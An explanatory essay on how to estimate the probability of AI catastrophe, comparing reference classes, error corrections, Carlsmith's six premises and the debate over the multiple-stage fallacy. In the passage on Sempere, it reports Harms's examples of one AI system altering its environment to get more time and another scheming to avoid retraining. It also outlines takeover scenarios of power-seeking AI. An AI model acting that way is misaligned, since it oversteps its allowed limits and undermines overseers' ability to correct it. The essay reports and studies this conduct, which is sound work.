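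**Failed predictions of doom.** People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it hasn't happened. Those who worry about AI resemble the earlier prophets in forecasting an unprecedented disaster within their own lifetimes. Survivorship biases this record, because nobody could be around to record a correct prediction of extinction. But it doesn't explain failures such as the predictions of famines in the 1970s that would have killed hundreds of millions, since many people would have survived to confirm them. A more serious problem is that the class mixes readings of scripture with arguments from physics or biology, and a long list of failed prophecies is weak evidence of how often the scientific arguments fail. The comparison is also about the people making the prediction, not about AI, so it overlaps with deference and with the error discount.

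**Jumps in economic growth.** Robin Hanson treats AI as a possible third jump in the speed of growth, after farming and industry. On his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The first jump was nearly 300-fold and the second 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months. The comparison relies on each jump having followed a new way of producing things. It is mainly an argument about how fast the world might change, and it bears little on whether humanity would survive. Both earlier jumps left people in charge of the new economy, and people worried about AI doubt that the next one would. Two cases are also too few to support much of a base rate. By the rule of succession, two jumps without a catastrophe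 give a 25% chance of catastrophe in the third, but most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post gave Hanson's model as an example of an argument oversold as an "outside view".

### Normal technology or new species?

Much of the current dispute is between the first two comparisons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but reject treating it as a separate species. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new invention. Factory owners, for example, took decades to reorganise production around electric motors. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice failures and correct them.

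In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would be fatal if developers built it with anything like current methods. Developers train these systems without designing their inner workings, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting AI would have goals nobody chose and could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to stop it. If they are right, slow adoption by factories and hospitals offers little protection.

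In January 2026, a reviewer of this book tried to find a middle position between it and its critics. The reviewer treated AI as one more powerful technology, like the internet, nuclear energy and biotechnology, and called this the outside view. A commenter strongly disagreed, saying the reviewer had merely picked one analogy and called it the outside view. The reviewer conceded that this was probably the weakest part of the review and remained unsure what to conclude.

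The history of technology is real evidence, but someone who chooses it over the history of species as the reference class has already assumed that AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this assumption, mostly from how organisations adopt technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue against it. Both arguments rely on the inside view, which is needed here because a base rate for "technologies like AI" can't settle whether AI is like those technologies.

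### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek described it in 2007, it arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability depends on which classification we use. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old customer is to die this year. She smokes and runs marathons. Smokers her age die more often than average, and runners less often. Data on runners who smoke would be more relevant but scarcer, and if the insurer keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only her.

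Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, although many people think it affects only those that define probability as a frequency. He proposes to solve part of the problem by treating all probabilities as conditional. A woman who smokes and runs has one probability of death given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and neither is simply her probability of death. He accepts that this doesn't tell anyone which probability to act on.

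With a million customers, the insurer can check whether its predictions were accurate for smokers, runners and many other groups, and adjust them where they weren't. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. People estimating AI risk can't check their predictions as the insurer does, because the arrival of superhuman AI is an individual case.

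Several imperfect reference classes can still constrain an estimate. Suppose someone would put the risk at 0.1% if the history of technology were the right guide and at 40% if the history of displaced species were (both figures are invented). If they give the first comparison 85% of the weight and the second 15%, the average is about 6%. They would have to give the comparison with species less than about 2% of the weight to get below 1%, and about three-quarters to get above 30%. Someone who finds both comparisons partly convincing therefore has a reason to avoid very low and very high estimates.

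The constraint is only as good as the figures and weights behind it, though, and the figure for displaced species is hardly more than a guess. The calculation also assumes that one of the two comparisons is roughly right, but AI may differ from both technologies and species in ways that matter more than the similarities. Still, the method is useful because it shows what someone with an extreme estimate has to believe. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% has to be almost certain that AI is like other technologies, not just think it probable.

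### Is this century likely to be the most important?

Another base-rate argument compares the present with all other times, including the future. If an existential catastrophe happened this century and people could have prevented it, this would probably be the most important time in history. So any reason to doubt that we live at such a time also counts against many AI catastrophe scenarios.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures the importance of a time by how much good people can expect to do with a given amount of resources. He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. The Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years, so if humanity survives, the number of future people could be vast. If a hundred trillion people will live in total, your chance of being among the million most influential, before you look at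 any evidence, is 1 in 100 million. In the same way, the chance that a random Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for publishing a result, may provide a factor of only about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He doesn't see how informal arguments about future technology could provide so much stronger evidence.

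MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most influential time ever "fishy". If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them in a random-looking order, you have no reason to doubt the shuffle, even though that exact order was incredibly unlikely. If they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their own reasoning, because such mistakes are common. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant ones. His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

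In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 blog post that became the chapter, MacAskill makes a rough calculation. He supposes that people in one century out of a hundred would have strong-seeming evidence that their own time was the decisive one, even though it wasn't. Such evidence could then raise the odds by a factor of 100 at most, turning a prior of 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 1,000. He arrives at a probability between 0.1% and 1%, but says this range feels made up and unstable.

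Toby Ord replied in the comments that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. Extinction can happen only once, and so can an event that permanently fixes which values control the future. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the prior chance that the decisive event falls in a given century should decline over time rather than stay the same for every century up to some arbitrary end date.

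Ord used the rule of succession to illustrate how the choice of reference class affects a base rate. The rule gives a risk of 1 in 2,002 for the next century, and a variant he prefers, which treats very high and very low risks as more plausible than middling ones, gives 1 in 4,002. He then argued for measuring history by the number of people who have lived instead of the number of years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history. This raises the two figures to about 5% and 2.5%. Ord thought the available evidence could easily push them above 10%.

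MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people, but he had several objections to Ord's prior:

- It is very sensitive to the starting date, as the table above also shows.
- If the first person ever to live used the rule to ask whether they were the strongest person who would ever live, they would say 50%, even if they knew that billions would follow.
- If exactly three people will ever live, the chances that the rule assigns to them add up to 3/4, although one of them must be the most influential.
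- The rule gives the same probability to "some set of values will take permanent control this century" and to "fascist values will take permanent control this century", although the second is only one way for the first to happen.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one occurrence prevents later ones, or where the number of people to come is radically uncertain. This excludes contests of strength among a known number of people. To meet the last objection, he suggested first deciding how long you would expect to wait for a 50% chance of each event. You would assign a longer wait to a more specific event, then use the rule only to lower the estimate as time passes without the event.

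He also thought that MacAskill's approach proved too much, because it would show that there was almost no chance of extinction in the next century, whatever weapons people had invented. And MacAskill gets his tiny prior by supposing that an enormous number of people will live after us, which already assumes that humanity won't die out soon.

This last point seems right, and it matters a good deal for AI risk. MacAskill asks whether we are unusually influential, and his prior is a reasonable starting point if we already know that the future will be vast. Someone estimating the chance of catastrophe doesn't know that, so Ord's approach fits the question better. But Ord's 5% covers any event that settles humanity's future, including a good one, so it isn't an estimate of catastrophe either. It would also be about a hundred times lower if he had counted centuries instead of people.

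A person who can't decide between the two priors will end up much closer to Ord's. If they give his 5% only a tenth of the weight, their combined prior is at least 0.5%, or 500,000 times higher than 1 in 100 million. MacAskill accepted that uncertainty about the prior would have this kind of effect. His argument from the prior therefore works only for someone nearly certain that his way of setting it is correct.

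His suspicion of fishy conclusions doesn't depend on such a low prior. With Ord's 5% as the prior, evidence that favoured the claim by a factor of 100 would raise its probability to 84%, while a factor of 3 would raise it to only 14%. The right factor depends on how often arguments this persuasive turn out to be wrong.

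## Correcting an argument for its own possible errors

Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 80%. That figure is right only if the argument is sound, so anyone who adopts it as their own credence has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the argument contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, criticised this assumption in scientific safety reports and gave a formula for correcting it. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

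P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The reader also has to estimate P(A), the chance that it is sound, and P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if it isn't.

A reader who gives the 80% argument an even chance of being sound, and whose fallback is 2%, arrives at an estimate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 2% = 41%. The formula can also raise an estimate. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, and one such report in a thousand contains a serious error. With a fallback of 1%, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of an error, so the result would be about the same if the report's figure were zero.

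| Argument's estimate | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 2% | 41% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 15% | 7% |

The last two rows start from the same estimate and the same doubt about the argument, but the correction lowers one and raises the other because it always moves an estimate towards the fallback, which is what one would believe without the argument. For AI, the fallback depends on the choice of reference class. A flaw in an argument for catastrophe only returns the estimate to the fallback, though people who find one sometimes talk as if the risk were then zero.

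Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. They agree that, in general, it can. But almost any estimate we would use if the argument were wrong is higher than one in a billion, so doubt raises an estimate that low. For the same reason, it lowers an estimate close to 100%. For an estimate of 5% or 10%, it isn't obvious which way doubt should move it.

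### How often careful arguments fail

To use the formula, a reader needs a rough idea of how often arguments that look sound are flawed. Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals had withdrawn about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions also miss errors that nobody has noticed. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, though most were rounding or copying errors, which needn't affect a paper's conclusion.

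They divide the possible errors into three types, with an example of each:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.
- The model may leave something out. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics but neglected the decay of one ingredient, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
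- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The chance that an argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculation is correct. With invented figures of 80%, 75% and 99%, the product is about 59%. The arithmetic in arguments about AI catastrophe is usually simple, so most of the doubt is about the theory of how advanced systems would behave and the model of how companies and governments would respond.

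Their main case is particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Before one collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times larger than the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to courts that must assess such experiments. It reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is more certainty than anyone can have in their own reasoning.

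Researchers found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, without allowing for survivorship bias. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. So a flaw in an argument, whether for safety or for danger, doesn't necessarily mean its conclusion is false.

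A second argument helps if it would still work when the first one fails. The case that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't create a dangerous black hole had this structure. Physicists expected any black hole the collider made to evaporate immediately. They also argued that if such black holes lasted and were dangerous, natural collisions would have created similar ones inside dense stars and destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see the stars. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. Arguments about AI risk tend to share assumptions about how future systems will pursue goals, so having several of them probably reduces the doubt by less than this.

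Some readers thought the method had absurd implications. It might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if the paper has a 90% chance of being badly wrong, a reader should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million, because the 10% chance that it is not badly wrong accounts for most of the result.

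The examples from biomedical retractions and accelerator physics are good evidence that experts make mistakes in careful quantitative work. They are less useful for estimating how often speculative arguments about future technologies such as AI fail. That rate could be 20% or 90%, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Weighting by precision

The soundness formula treats every argument as either sound or unsound. Often it is more natural to think of an estimate as a measurement that is probably off by some amount. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction of this sort in 2011. He was concerned with rough calculations that made some charities look astonishingly effective. A donor who sees such a calculation also has a prior, which is what they would expect of a typical charity, and Karnofsky combines the two according to their precision:

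combined estimate = (prior × its precision + new estimate × its precision) / (sum of the two precisions)

Precision is one divided by the variance, which measures how widely the true value might differ from the estimate. Suppose charities of a certain type usually save 10 lives per million dollars, and someone calculates that a new one will save 100. If the prior of 10 and the calculation are equally precise, a donor should expect 55. If the typical error in the calculation is three times the spread among charities, the calculation has only a ninth of the prior's precision, and the donor should expect 19. Like Kahneman and Tversky's formula for book sales, this adjustment keeps only part of the distance between the estimate and the average.

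For probabilities, it makes sense to do the averaging in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A prior of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, and an estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0. If they are equally precise, the combined figure is −2.3, which is a probability of about 9%. The result depends heavily on the precisions:

| Precision of the 50% estimate compared with the 1% prior | Combined probability |
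|---|---|
| One-third | 3% |
| Equal | 9% |
| Three times | 24% |

With the soundness formula, a 50% estimate, an even chance of soundness and a 1% fallback would give 25.5% instead of 9%. This is again the difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. The choice depends on the type of doubt. Someone who isn't sure whether an argument applies to the real world at all should use the soundness formula. If they accept the argument but think its numbers are rough, weighting by precision is better. Most doubts about AI catastrophe seem closer to the first type. For example, people ask whether advanced systems will have goals of their own, and if they won't, much of the argument for high risk fails.

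A charity evaluator could estimate the precisions by comparing early calculations with what the charities later achieved, but there are no later results for AI catastrophe. The spread of expert opinion isn't a good substitute, because experts who make the same mistake will agree closely. A person's confidence isn't much better, because people do badly at giving ranges that they are 98% sure contain the right answer.

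The prior is also much less precise for AI than for charities. Donors can base theirs on thousands of other charities, whereas the rule of succession gave probabilities from 0.005% to 53% for a catastrophe in the next century, depending on where the record started. A prior that uncertain shouldn't pull an estimate very far. Karnofsky's method therefore helps the sceptic less than it may seem to, unless they can defend a particular reference class.

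### Sempere's reasons for a discount

A person could accept all this and still not know whether to give an argument for high AI risk a 30% or a 90% chance of being sound. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tries to explain why he would choose a fairly low figure. He belongs to Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose estimates were higher than the average superforecaster's. He puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10% and is arguing against estimates such as 80%.

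His first reason is that arguments are selected before anyone hears them. A small community of intelligent people has spent years producing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and he thinks no group has put as much work into arguments against this. In an exchange he quotes, a colleague compares this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for Christianity absurd rarely spend their careers refuting it, so a newcomer will find that believers have an answer to every common objection. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million will usually work on something else.

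Suppose 100 good arguments exist on each side, and researchers have found 60 for high risk and 10 for low risk. A fair-minded reader who studies all 70 will think the case for high risk is far stronger. This bias is separate from the selection of people described earlier, since it would mislead the reader even if every researcher were honest and evaluated each argument correctly.

His second reason is social pressure. He has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk. He also took part in a rationality camp for young people, and came to think that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to unusual ideas, whether or not those ideas are true. An instructor told him that the camp had since become independent of its parent organisation and tried to address such problems.

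He also distrusts long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. His example from outside AI is a land value tax, which in theory is unusually efficient because owners can't respond by producing less land. In practice, somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without its buildings, and the efficiency may disappear in doing so. He thinks arguments about AI could fail in a similar way. Many early arguments imagined systems quite unlike today's neural networks, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. Even if an arbitrarily powerful system would be deadly, the first systems to overtake humans might not be.

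The concern about selection seems the most important of the three, but it can't show that the conclusion is false. Sempere's colleague points out that defenders of evolution also built up a large collection of answers to creationists, and they were right. Selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of good arguments on one side and to how rarely the other side has a reply. It is a weaker reason to distrust a particular argument that a reader has checked. The imbalance has probably shrunk, since sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have now developed their case at length.

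The evidence about social pressure is weaker. People who move to the Bay Area may raise their estimates because they give in to pressure from new friends, or because they learn things from researchers there that they couldn't have learned at home. Sempere says that what happened at the camp changed his own view, but that he doesn't necessarily expect this to generalise.

His suspicion of old concepts was reasonable, though some of them have since proved useful. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions one system that altered its environment to give itself more time for a task, and another that schemed to avoid retraining. These look like small versions of the power-seeking that early writers predicted. They don't show that such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, and one of Harms's readers thought the second system had generalised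 reasonably from what its developers taught it.

Sempere suggests splitting an estimate into parts, much as Ord and colleagues do. A forecaster asks what probability a model gives, whether its concepts are good enough to support the reasoning, and how high the risk is if they aren't. He doesn't derive his 10% this way. If the risk is 2% when the argument is unsound, reducing an 80% estimate to 10% requires giving the argument only about a 10% chance of being sound. His reasons justify some discount, but it's hard to see how they could justify one that large by themselves. He may have found the arguments less convincing to begin with.

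He acknowledges that he may have been rationalising a gut feeling in the essay, and that he was reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody holds any more. He also worries that he may have made it impossible for other people's arguments to change his mind. Any error discount carries this risk, because somebody who answers each new argument with "but clever people can argue for anything" will never learn from a good one. To avoid this, they could decide on the size of the discount before reading an argument and say what kind of evidence would reduce it.

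### Carlsmith's six premises

It is easier to see where an argument might be wrong if its author writes out every step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
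| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

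Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Small adjustments to the credences can produce a change like that. If Carlsmith had raised the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would have been just over 10%. None would have risen by more than 12 percentage points, and few people could say with confidence that 46% was a worse answer than 40%. Carlsmith was aware of this sensitivity. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

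He had two doubts that he described as coming from the "outside view". The first was that the scenario seemed to him one very specific way for the future to go, and he thought such visions were generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The second was that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. In the terms used here, the first doubt is an error discount and the second is a warning about whom to defer to.

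He had already tried to allow for both when he chose the numbers, if only "hazily", so a reader who discounts the 5% because futuristic scenarios are usually wrong will count the same doubt twice. This problem is common with published estimates because the soundness formula requires P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound, but a careful author often reports something closer to P(X) and rarely says exactly how much they have already discounted.

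Mistakes in this argument also may not mean that the true risk is lower. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could seize power even if some of the premises are false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and anything that happens after 2070.

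### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's method, including Nate Soares, say that splitting a prediction into many steps makes the total too low. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. He describes three mistakes, which Harms quotes in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*:

- People don't raise their credences enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened.
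- They tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost any event look unlikely.
- They forget that an event can come about by other routes, without passing through every stage on the list.

Small differences in the probability given to each stage matter a lot when there are many stages. Six stages at 60% each give a total of 5%, while six at 90% give 53%. Someone who feels that 90% is too bold for a claim about the future, and writes 60% for each stage to be safe, reduces the total by a factor of more than ten.

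The mistake about conditioning is probably the hardest to notice. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, each of six stages on the way to catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each stage has a 60% chance on average, and a forecaster who multiplies the six averages together gets 5%. The correct answer is 27%, because the forecaster has to calculate the chance of catastrophe separately for each case (53% if AI is hard to control and 0.07% if it is easy) and then average the two.

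The forecaster could also reach 27% by multiplying, but only with the right conditional probabilities. If the first stage happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second stage has a 75% chance. If the second happens too, the third has an 84% chance, and the last three have 88%, 89% and 90%. Very few people's credences rise like this when they work through a list. Carlsmith's don't, but his premises concern quite different things, so there is no reason to expect his credences to follow such a neat pattern.

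None of this makes multiplication a fallacy. For any three events, it is a theorem that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and the same holds for any number of events. If a catastrophe really requires six things to happen, its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities, however low that turns out to be. The opposite mistake is also common. People often judge a detailed story more likely than it is because each part of it sounds plausible, and they forget that all the parts have to be true together.

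Carlsmith knew about these problems and checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six and by restating it as a list of ways for things to go well. Every version gave about 5%. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also noted that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

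Sempere was uneasy that people around him so readily dismissed Carlsmith's low number as a product of his method. Sempere would give some probability to the method being biased and some to a catastrophe really requiring several separate steps. This seems right. The charge of fallacy is useful only if the critic can say which stage has the wrong probability or which alternative route to catastrophe is missing.

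The effect doesn't always favour optimists. Someone could list six things that have to go right for humanity to survive, give each a 60% chance and conclude that survival has a 5% probability. If they had also reached 5% for catastrophe by listing things that have to go wrong, the two probabilities would add up to 10% instead of 100%. Anyone who has used one kind of list could try the other and check how close the two results come to adding up to 100%.

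Vredenburgh explains that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and then ask how a catastrophe could happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue for starting instead with the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then looking for ways people might be saved. In one of their "survival stories", AI becomes extremely powerful but developers succeed in giving it human values. The two approaches must agree if applied perfectly, but in practice the second may help people notice when all their hopes rest on the same assumption.

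### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

An exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test of both sides. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He considered this terrifyingly high, but it is far below the authors' near-certainty. He listed five things that might prevent the catastrophe, each with its probability if the earlier ones have failed:

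| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% |
| People see warning signs and shut the systems down | 60% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

All five have to fail, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

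Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. At each stage he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed, and he still thought each later one had a reasonable chance of working. He contrasted this with Nate Silver's forecast that listed several stages at which Donald Trump's presidential campaign might collapse. A candidate who has survived the first three stages will very likely survive the rest. He thought the failure of one AI safeguard was weaker evidence about the others.

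Harms replied that writing "given the earlier stages" next to a number doesn't mean that someone has really imagined the situation. His best example is the third stage. By then ordinary training has failed to align the systems, yet several of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for optimism involve directing AI through more training of the same sort. Those reasons had already supported the 70% at the second stage, so Bentham's Bulldog was counting them twice. Together the two stages give alignment a 91% chance of success, and Harms asked whether it would be more natural to treat them as a single stage with that probability.

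He also objected to Bentham's Bulldog's remark that "the outside view on each step" supports considerable uncertainty. Applying a vague sense of uncertainty to each step separately doesn't turn it into a base rate. Suppose somebody divides the next hundred years into single years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds about right for a year they know nothing about, such as 2093. Using that figure for every year, they would conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone within the century, almost entirely because they chose to use a hundred steps.

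Harms mentioned alternative routes to catastrophe, including people using AI to commit atrocities, a single hostile system in a world of friendly ones, and a gradual loss of human control as AI outcompetes people. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%, and thought it more likely than misalignment. Quoting only the 2.6% therefore understates how worried he is.

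Harms then divided the fourth stage into five steps. An AI system has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%, not 60%. But this is the kind of reasoning he had just criticised, applied to survival instead of catastrophe. If people had noticed the danger and defeated a hostile AI, a ban would probably be much more likely than before. His list usefully shows how much the 60% includes, but it doesn't establish that 33% is a better estimate.

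Suppose that removing the double counting lowers the third stage's chance of working from 70% to 40%. The total then rises from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the fourth stage's chance also falls to 33%, the total is 8.7%. These criticisms could easily more than triple the estimate, but they don't bring it anywhere near the level that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. To get there, someone would have to show that alignment itself is very unlikely to succeed, which depends on facts about AI rather than on how the probabilities are multiplied.

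Harms recommends replacing the five stages with two. The first is whether anyone builds superintelligence, which a frightening incident might prevent, and the second is whether it turns out well if someone does. This avoids some of the double counting. It also makes clear that a person who expects a ban isn't disagreeing with the book, whose claim is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. The remaining numbers from Bentham's Bulldog give a 7.2% chance of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) if superintelligence exists and nobody shuts it down. But asking only whether things will "turn out well" hides all the reasoning that made it possible to find the double counting.

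Harms had taken "ordinary training" to mean one technique, in which people rate an AI's answers, and argued that it was going out of date. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using the technique's name as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and accepted the correction. It weakens Harms's case against the second stage but strengthens his complaint about the third, since more of the methods listed under the third now belong to the stage that has already failed.

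Yudkowsky's own estimate needs an error correction too. He avoids giving a number, partly because his estimates have been unstable, but Harms guesses that he is about 99% sure of catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. One commenter didn't see how anyone could become that certain just because every alignment proposal they had examined seemed to fail. Another replied that less pessimistic researchers were placing too much hope in solutions that nobody had thought of yet. Under the soundness formula, somebody with a fallback of 20% can reach 99% only if they are nearly 99% sure that the argument is sound, even if the argument makes catastrophe completely certain.

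## What an adjusted estimate means for decisions

Someone who started at 50% and made all three corrections might end up at 5% or 1%. Whether this should change what they do depends on what they are deciding. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a loss L. If people simply weigh costs against expected benefits, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is higher than

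C / (f × L)

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government values avoiding catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. A $10 billion safety programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.01%, so it is worth funding whether the estimate is 50% or 1%. A ban that costs $10 trillion and removes the same share is worth it only if the risk is above 10%, so adjusting an estimate from 50% to 5% would reverse the decision on the ban.

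### Why a modest estimate can still be worrying

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks modesty is itself a reason to take existential risk seriously. He calls himself an agnostic and assumes the risk is fairly low, but he is very unsure. People could estimate it from humanity's record of survival, specialists' opinions, the arguments themselves, or the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which might mean that intelligent species tend to die out early. Chappell doesn't know which approach is best, so he spreads his credence over all of them, and some give high estimates. He finds anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for this century and leans towards 1%, though he admits he more or less made these numbers up. They cover existential catastrophe from every cause, so his figure for AI alone can't be higher.

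If you give 10% credence to a model that puts the risk at 20%, your total estimate is at least 0.1 × 20% = 2%, even if every other model puts the risk at zero. This is the error formula with a fallback estimate of zero. To get the total below 0.1%, you would have to give that model less than 0.5% credence. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell concludes that one credible route to very high stakes is enough. He can imagine an argument that would lower his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that would refute all the pessimistic models.

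The philosopher David Thorstad questions the stakes instead of the probability. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five. The gain is one century however high the constant risk is. Chappell replies that he needs only some credence that the risk will fall later, perhaps because people have settled distant stars or because safe AI protects them from other dangers. He also cites an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing the risk is worth the cost even if only people already alive count.

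### Where the weights come from

Chappell's arithmetic doesn't explain why the gloomy model should get 10% credence rather than 0.1%. Readers pressed him on this after he published a shorter argument, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. It claims that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will build a technology they can't be confident of surviving.

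One reader argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for any particular decade should be far below 1%. Chappell answered that a decade is not typical if it follows surprising progress and a fair number of experts expect more progress during it.

Another reader pointed out that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including many more professors than expect advanced AI soon, and that the stakes would be enormous if they were right. The reader asked whether a modest person should therefore give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true. A third reader replied that supernatural claims, unlike predictions of advanced AI, conflict with a scientific view of the world.

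That reply is a reasonable argument about which claims are credible, but it doesn't follow from modesty alone. Chappell seems to accept this. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward big enough to make paying look worthwhile. Chappell assigns such promises a lower probability as the stakes grow. He doesn't do this for existential risk because he finds those stakes much more credible, and he says he has little to add for anyone who doesn't share that judgement.

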